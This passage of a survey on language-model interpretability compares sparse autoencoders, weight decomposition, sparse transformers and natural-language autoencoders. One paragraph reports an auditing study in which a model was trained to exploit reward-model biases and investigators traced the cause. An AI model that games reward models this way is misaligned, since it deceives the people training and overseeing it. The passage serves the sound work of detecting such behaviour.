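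A block takes the same values in every prompt that contains its concept, so each concept always contributes the same vector after decoding. The reconstruction is the sum of these vectors, whatever the size of the blocks. El Harzli and colleagues suggest that larger blocks might separate the concepts more finely, but in this version of the method they can't represent anything that a single latent per concept couldn't. The experiment shows that, for these prompts, a sum of single features was good enough to produce combinations that the dictionary was not trained on.

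That makes it a useful contrast to the artificial data. An ordinary SAE has to discover the directions and then decide which latents are active, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found errors in both steps. Here the researchers supplied the list of concepts and specified which ones each prompt contained, so the dictionary can only include concepts that someone thought of in advance. The comparison is loose because El Harzli and colleagues did not train an ordinary SAE on the same prompts. The combinations were new to the dictionary, but Stable Diffusion was surely trained on such combinations, including many images of blond people with blue eyes.

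Each of the example prompts also describes a single person. If a prompt described a man and a woman, a plain sum of concepts would not show which of them is blond.

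## Whether one dictionary can match the units the model uses

El Harzli and colleagues used a list of concepts, but researchers have no such list for a language model's activations. They have to learn a dictionary and hope that its latents match the units the model uses.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

An ordinary SAE's loss ignores the later layers, so some researchers expect the SAE to find features of the activations, which are patterns that help describe them. These could differ from features of the model, which are the quantities that later layers use.

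Text contains far more regularities than a finite model can learn to use, and many of them remain in the activations because activations are transformed inputs. Suppose the inputs to a small model are pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as unrelated. The activations will still follow a curve, and a dictionary will use latents to represent it.

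The loss also doesn't depend on whether the model uses a pattern or ignores it. If two models had identical activations but different later layers, training would produce the same dictionary for both. But no single dictionary could match both models if one used "blue" and "square" separately and the other used only the combination "blue square".

The directions that later layers read may not stand out in the activations. Suppose three neurons together compute the square of x for whole numbers from 0 to 3, and the next layer adds their outputs with weights 1, 2 and 2.

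| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(x − 2) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Only the activation's component along (1, 2, 2) affects the next layer, but no activation points in that direction. As x grows, the activation moves first along (1, 0, 0), then along (1, 1, 0) and then along (1, 1, 1). An SAE could rebuild it perfectly from these three directions. Each latent would fire above a certain value of x, so a person could easily label it, but none would represent the square of x. Here one can find the direction (1, 2, 2) by looking up the weights, but that is much harder in a layer that computes thousands of functions at once with overlapping sets of neurons.

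Intervening on a latent shows whether its direction affects the output, but it can't establish that the model uses that exact direction, because a nearby one would affect the output too. It is also hard to say exactly what the model should do after the intervention if the latent is correct.

Another reply is that a dictionary only has to translate the model's state into human terms, so it would matter little that the model divides things differently. If squares and circles are the only shapes, latents for "red square" and "red circle" together contain everything about "red", and adding up their effects gives the effect of "red". But the raw neurons would meet the same standard. They contain every feature with no reconstruction error, and researchers learn dictionaries because neurons are so hard to use as units.

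Transcoders use more information, since they learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. But if the MLP only rotated the activations, training would still favor learning latents for each stretch of the unused curve.

The argument shows that fitting activations can't guarantee a match, but it doesn't show that the match is usually poor. Ma and colleagues found lower residuals for SAE latents than for rotated mixtures of them, which would be hard to explain if dictionaries were unrelated to later layers. SAEs also don't always merge features, because composed latents take up more space in a dictionary. But even when the loss favours separate latents, the model may use the combinations.

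### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

A model may also have no single correct dictionary. For example, a model could store 1,000 animals in 50 dimensions, with one dimension for each attribute, such as size, furriness or tail length. Each animal's direction is a mix of these attributes. If that direction has length 1, its component along a typical attribute is about 0.14 (1/√50), positive or negative.

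Some circuits in this model look up facts about cats, so they read the "cat" direction. If the animals point in random directions, another animal typically changes this reading by about 0.14, and even the closest of the other 999 reaches a little under 0.5. A neuron with a threshold of 0.6 would therefore respond to cats alone. Other circuits read only "furriness", for example to work out whether someone with allergies might have a problem. The choice of dictionary determines which circuits look simple:

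| Dictionary | Circuit that reads "cat" | Circuit that reads "furriness" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | One strong connection | About 1,000 weak connections |
| 50 attributes | About 50 weak connections | One strong connection |

Using all 1,050 directions doesn't help. The animals alone add up to the whole activation, and so do the attributes, so together they add up to twice the activation. Halving every strength corrects the total, but then the "cat" circuit gets half its input from "cat" and half from the 50 attributes. Every circuit now appears to depend on a mix of animals and attributes, even though both kinds of feature have their own directions and a linear probe can read them.

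One objection is that "cat" is not a unit here, just a name for a bundle of attributes. The model couldn't distinguish a rabbit from an elephant if they shared all their attributes. A model that had to tell them apart would need separate directions for the animals' identities, and a single dictionary could then contain both identities and attributes. Real models may well work this way. But the imagined model still has circuits for facts about cats, and someone who saw only their 50 weak connections could easily miss them. The example can't show whether real circuits often use different units in this way.

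A practical response is to choose a dictionary to suit each question, as Leask and colleagues advise for dictionary size. Someone studying facts about cats can use the dictionary of animals, and someone studying allergies can use the dictionary of attributes. Several descriptions of the same activation can be correct and useful, just as one can describe a computer program line by line or by what its functions do. This approach works less well for someone who doesn't know in advance what to look for. Neither dictionary alone gives the shortest description of an unusually furry cat, which would be "cat" plus a little "furriness".

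### The strong feature hypothesis

Many directions in language models correspond to recognisable properties. The strong feature hypothesis is the much broader claim that a model's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, and that each direction has one meaning a person can understand. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and one could check its safety by going through the catalogue.

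However, some features may have meaning only within the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which corresponds to nothing in its input or output. If a language model had a similar feature, reading the texts on which the corresponding latent fires would reveal little about it, because the feature's meaning would depend on the procedure that uses it.

A model can also behave as if it had some knowledge without storing it as a feature. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. It may choose a move because of the combined result of thousands of positions, in which case no single internal variable contains the reason. The same could apply to goals. Bacteria behave as if they were trying to leave many descendants, but nothing inside them represents that aim.

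Finding a feature explains only part of the model's computation. For example, a latent for Arabic text shows where the model represents that the text is Arabic, but not whether it identified the text by its alphabet or its grammar.

Despite these objections, a dictionary can still help find an example of worrying behaviour if some important things have their own directions. The objections matter most for anyone who wants to conclude that a model is safe because nothing in the dictionary looks dangerous.

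### Do latents show that word meanings have parts?

Philosophers of language have a similar disagreement about words. Decompositionalists think the meaning of "king" consists of simpler meanings such as "male", "royal" and "leader", while holists think a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Evidence from language models seems to support holism, since the models place words with similar meanings close together. But if SAEs can rebuild any word's activation from a fixed set of latents, perhaps the latents are the simpler meanings.

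Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that being able to reproduce activations from a set of pieces does not show that the pieces are parts of meaning. He imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be interchangeable, so one could rebuild the words from a common stock of strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. To tell whether the pieces of an activation are parts of meaning, one has to examine the pieces themselves.

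His main example is "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* in which the narrator describes himself "growing grim about the mouth". In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on their one-layer model, only four latents fire noticeably:

| Latent | Strength, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| Forms of "grow" | 45% |
| Words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
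| Verbs related to the body | 8% |

Together the latents describe the word's role in the sentence quite well. But the first latent already contains nearly all of the meaning of "growing", and the others add grammar and context. Grindrod compares this to a problem that Jerry Fodor raised for definitions. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, that extra part must have nothing to do with colour yet still pick out only red things. If the extra part does depend on colour, it already means "red" by itself, and "coloured" adds nothing to the definition.

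Random samples from larger dictionaries look no more like basic meanings, and include latents for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. Nested dictionaries contain some latents that are more general, but also many specific ones. Grindrod concludes that latents are on the same level as words and belong with them in one network of similarities.

This network needs a countable set of features, but between any two directions there is always another. Grindrod answers that nothing meaningful lies halfway between salt and air conditioning. Gupta and colleagues' results for weekdays support this, since the positions between neighbouring days had little effect of their own. For a numerical quantity, as in *The Shape of Beliefs*, the positions in between do seem meaningful.

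There is stronger reason to doubt that latents prove decomposition than to doubt decomposition itself. "Growing" is a single example, which Grindrod chose because so few latents fired, and the samples rely on automatic labels. An SAE can also merge or absorb basic meanings that the model represents separately. The meta-SAE results suggest that the directions of specific latents share parts, though those parts include spelling as well as meaning.

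### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

If activations don't show what information later layers use, one solution is to start with the weights that extract it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) is part of a line of work that splits a model's weights into mechanisms and defines features in terms of those mechanisms. The mechanisms should add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, and most of them should be unused on any one input.

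Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled this up to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple pieces, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of a matrix reads the activation x along one direction v and writes the result along another direction u, so it outputs u(v·x). A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network predicts how much each piece matters at each token.

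The training then tests these predictions by switching off pieces that supposedly don't matter, fully or partly and in many combinations, and penalising any change in the model's output. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the output as much as possible.

This test is meant to prevent the equivalent of feature splitting. Suppose a decomposition replaced one general mechanism with many narrow pieces, one for each activation in the training data. The output would be correct if only the matching piece were on, but the test also leaves on some of the supposedly irrelevant pieces. Their outputs would add to the correct one, making it too large and turning it in the wrong direction.

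One dictionary seems able to match the units the model uses. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary. In the main decomposition, about 10,000 of 38,912 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

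The method also splits up attention without assuming that heads are the right units. Bushnaq and colleagues found one piece of a query matrix and one of a key matrix that together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing this pair's contribution destroyed that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. This is good evidence that a single attention behaviour can span several heads, but not that the layer implements more behaviours than it has heads.

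In the animal example, a decomposition of this kind could include both a piece that reads "cat" and a piece that reads "furriness", because the pieces have to add up to the weights, not to the activation. Nobody has yet shown such a case in a real language model.

The pieces still don't reproduce the model very well when only those that supposedly matter are switched on. The prediction loss is 2.72 with all the pieces on, compared with 2.71 for the original model, but it rises to 2.94 with only that subset. The original model had reached that level after about 12% of its training. The protection against damaging combinations is also limited. A search for the worst combination could remove only pieces that supposedly didn't matter, yet it changed the predictions moderately with 20 steps and ruined them with 320.

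The weight pieces consistently gave lower loss than transcoders at the same sparsity when each method used its usual training objective, but they had no consistent lead when both used the same objective. A commenter in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* wrote that the weight-based method would struggle to separate circuits in one layer that are all active on every token.

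The most important gap for combinations is the nonlinear step. Bushnaq and colleagues connect the pieces in attribution graphs, which show how strongly one piece influences another but not how several influences combine at a neuron. As with transcoders, it is unclear whether a neuron needs both of its inputs or just one.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan et al., 2026) replaces all of a model's attention and MLP matrices with sparse factors. The method fine-tunes the nonzero values to keep the full replacement working well, so the result may compute some things differently from the original. A variant of the method needs no data, which removes the risk of mistaking patterns in a dataset for patterns in the model.

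### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to train a less tangled model instead of untangling an existing one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. The researchers removed everything that a model didn't need for a simple task and counted what was left. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss. When the researchers deleted a circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance on its task fell severely, so the model depended on that circuit.

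In such a model, one can directly read the connections between units and the thresholds that turn them into an AND or an OR, neither of which a list of latents contains. But the explanation applies to a specially trained model rather than one that people already use.

The researchers try to close this gap with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary one. They train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a mixture of layers from both models still predicts text well. But two models can compute their activations differently even when those activations translate into each other, so a circuit in the sparse model is only a hypothesis about how the ordinary one works.

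### Describing an activation in sentences

A list of latents can't easily express who did what to whom, but a sentence can. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with ordinary English. One copy of the language model receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. A second copy, cut off at the layer under study, reads the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises

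‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the second copy's reconstruction.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, and later penalise the writer for straying too far from that style. The finished descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models.

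The descriptions also have some causal support. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, changed related words to match, and turned both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

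Their most relevant comparison with SAEs used a model trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. AI agents had to find out why the model behaved oddly. SAE latents revealed individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The sentences also linked these biases to the idea of reward-model bias, which helped the agents find the cause without access to the training data. The comparison isn't entirely fair to SAEs, because the model that wrote the sentences started as a copy of the biased model, so its weights already contained some information about those biases.

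The sentences often contain false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. General themes and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. On average, deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that even a perfect reconstruction would show only that the description identifies the activation, not that it explains what the activation does. For example, if the writer copied out the preceding text, the second copy of the model could recompute the activation from it, but the reader would learn nothing about the model. As with dictionaries, the loss measures only how well the method reproduces activations.

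Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit such copying by keeping descriptions shorter than many of the texts, though some descriptions still quote whole sentences. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence that descriptions also contain information that isn't copied from the text. It tests models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. When three such models received the same text, the descriptions of their activations gave three different answers, which the text alone can't explain.

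Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found information that a model doesn't readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when reading descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text. But with longer training, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and for revealing steps in mathematical problems, even as the reconstruction kept improving. This supports the objection that a better reconstruction isn't necessarily a better explanation.

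Rewarding true claims during a short final phase of training reduced false claims, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague. Describing every token of a long text also takes a lot of computation. Bazzani and Mossing instead described the average of many activations, which helped when the relevant information was present at many tokens and hurt when it was concentrated in a few.

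A fluent description of an activation can also leave out how the activation was formed. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, built activations by adding and subtracting words, as in the analogy that leads from "king" to "queen". The descriptions mostly named the resulting word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. That may be the right answer for someone who wants to know what an activation represents, but it doesn't show the parts or how they were combined.
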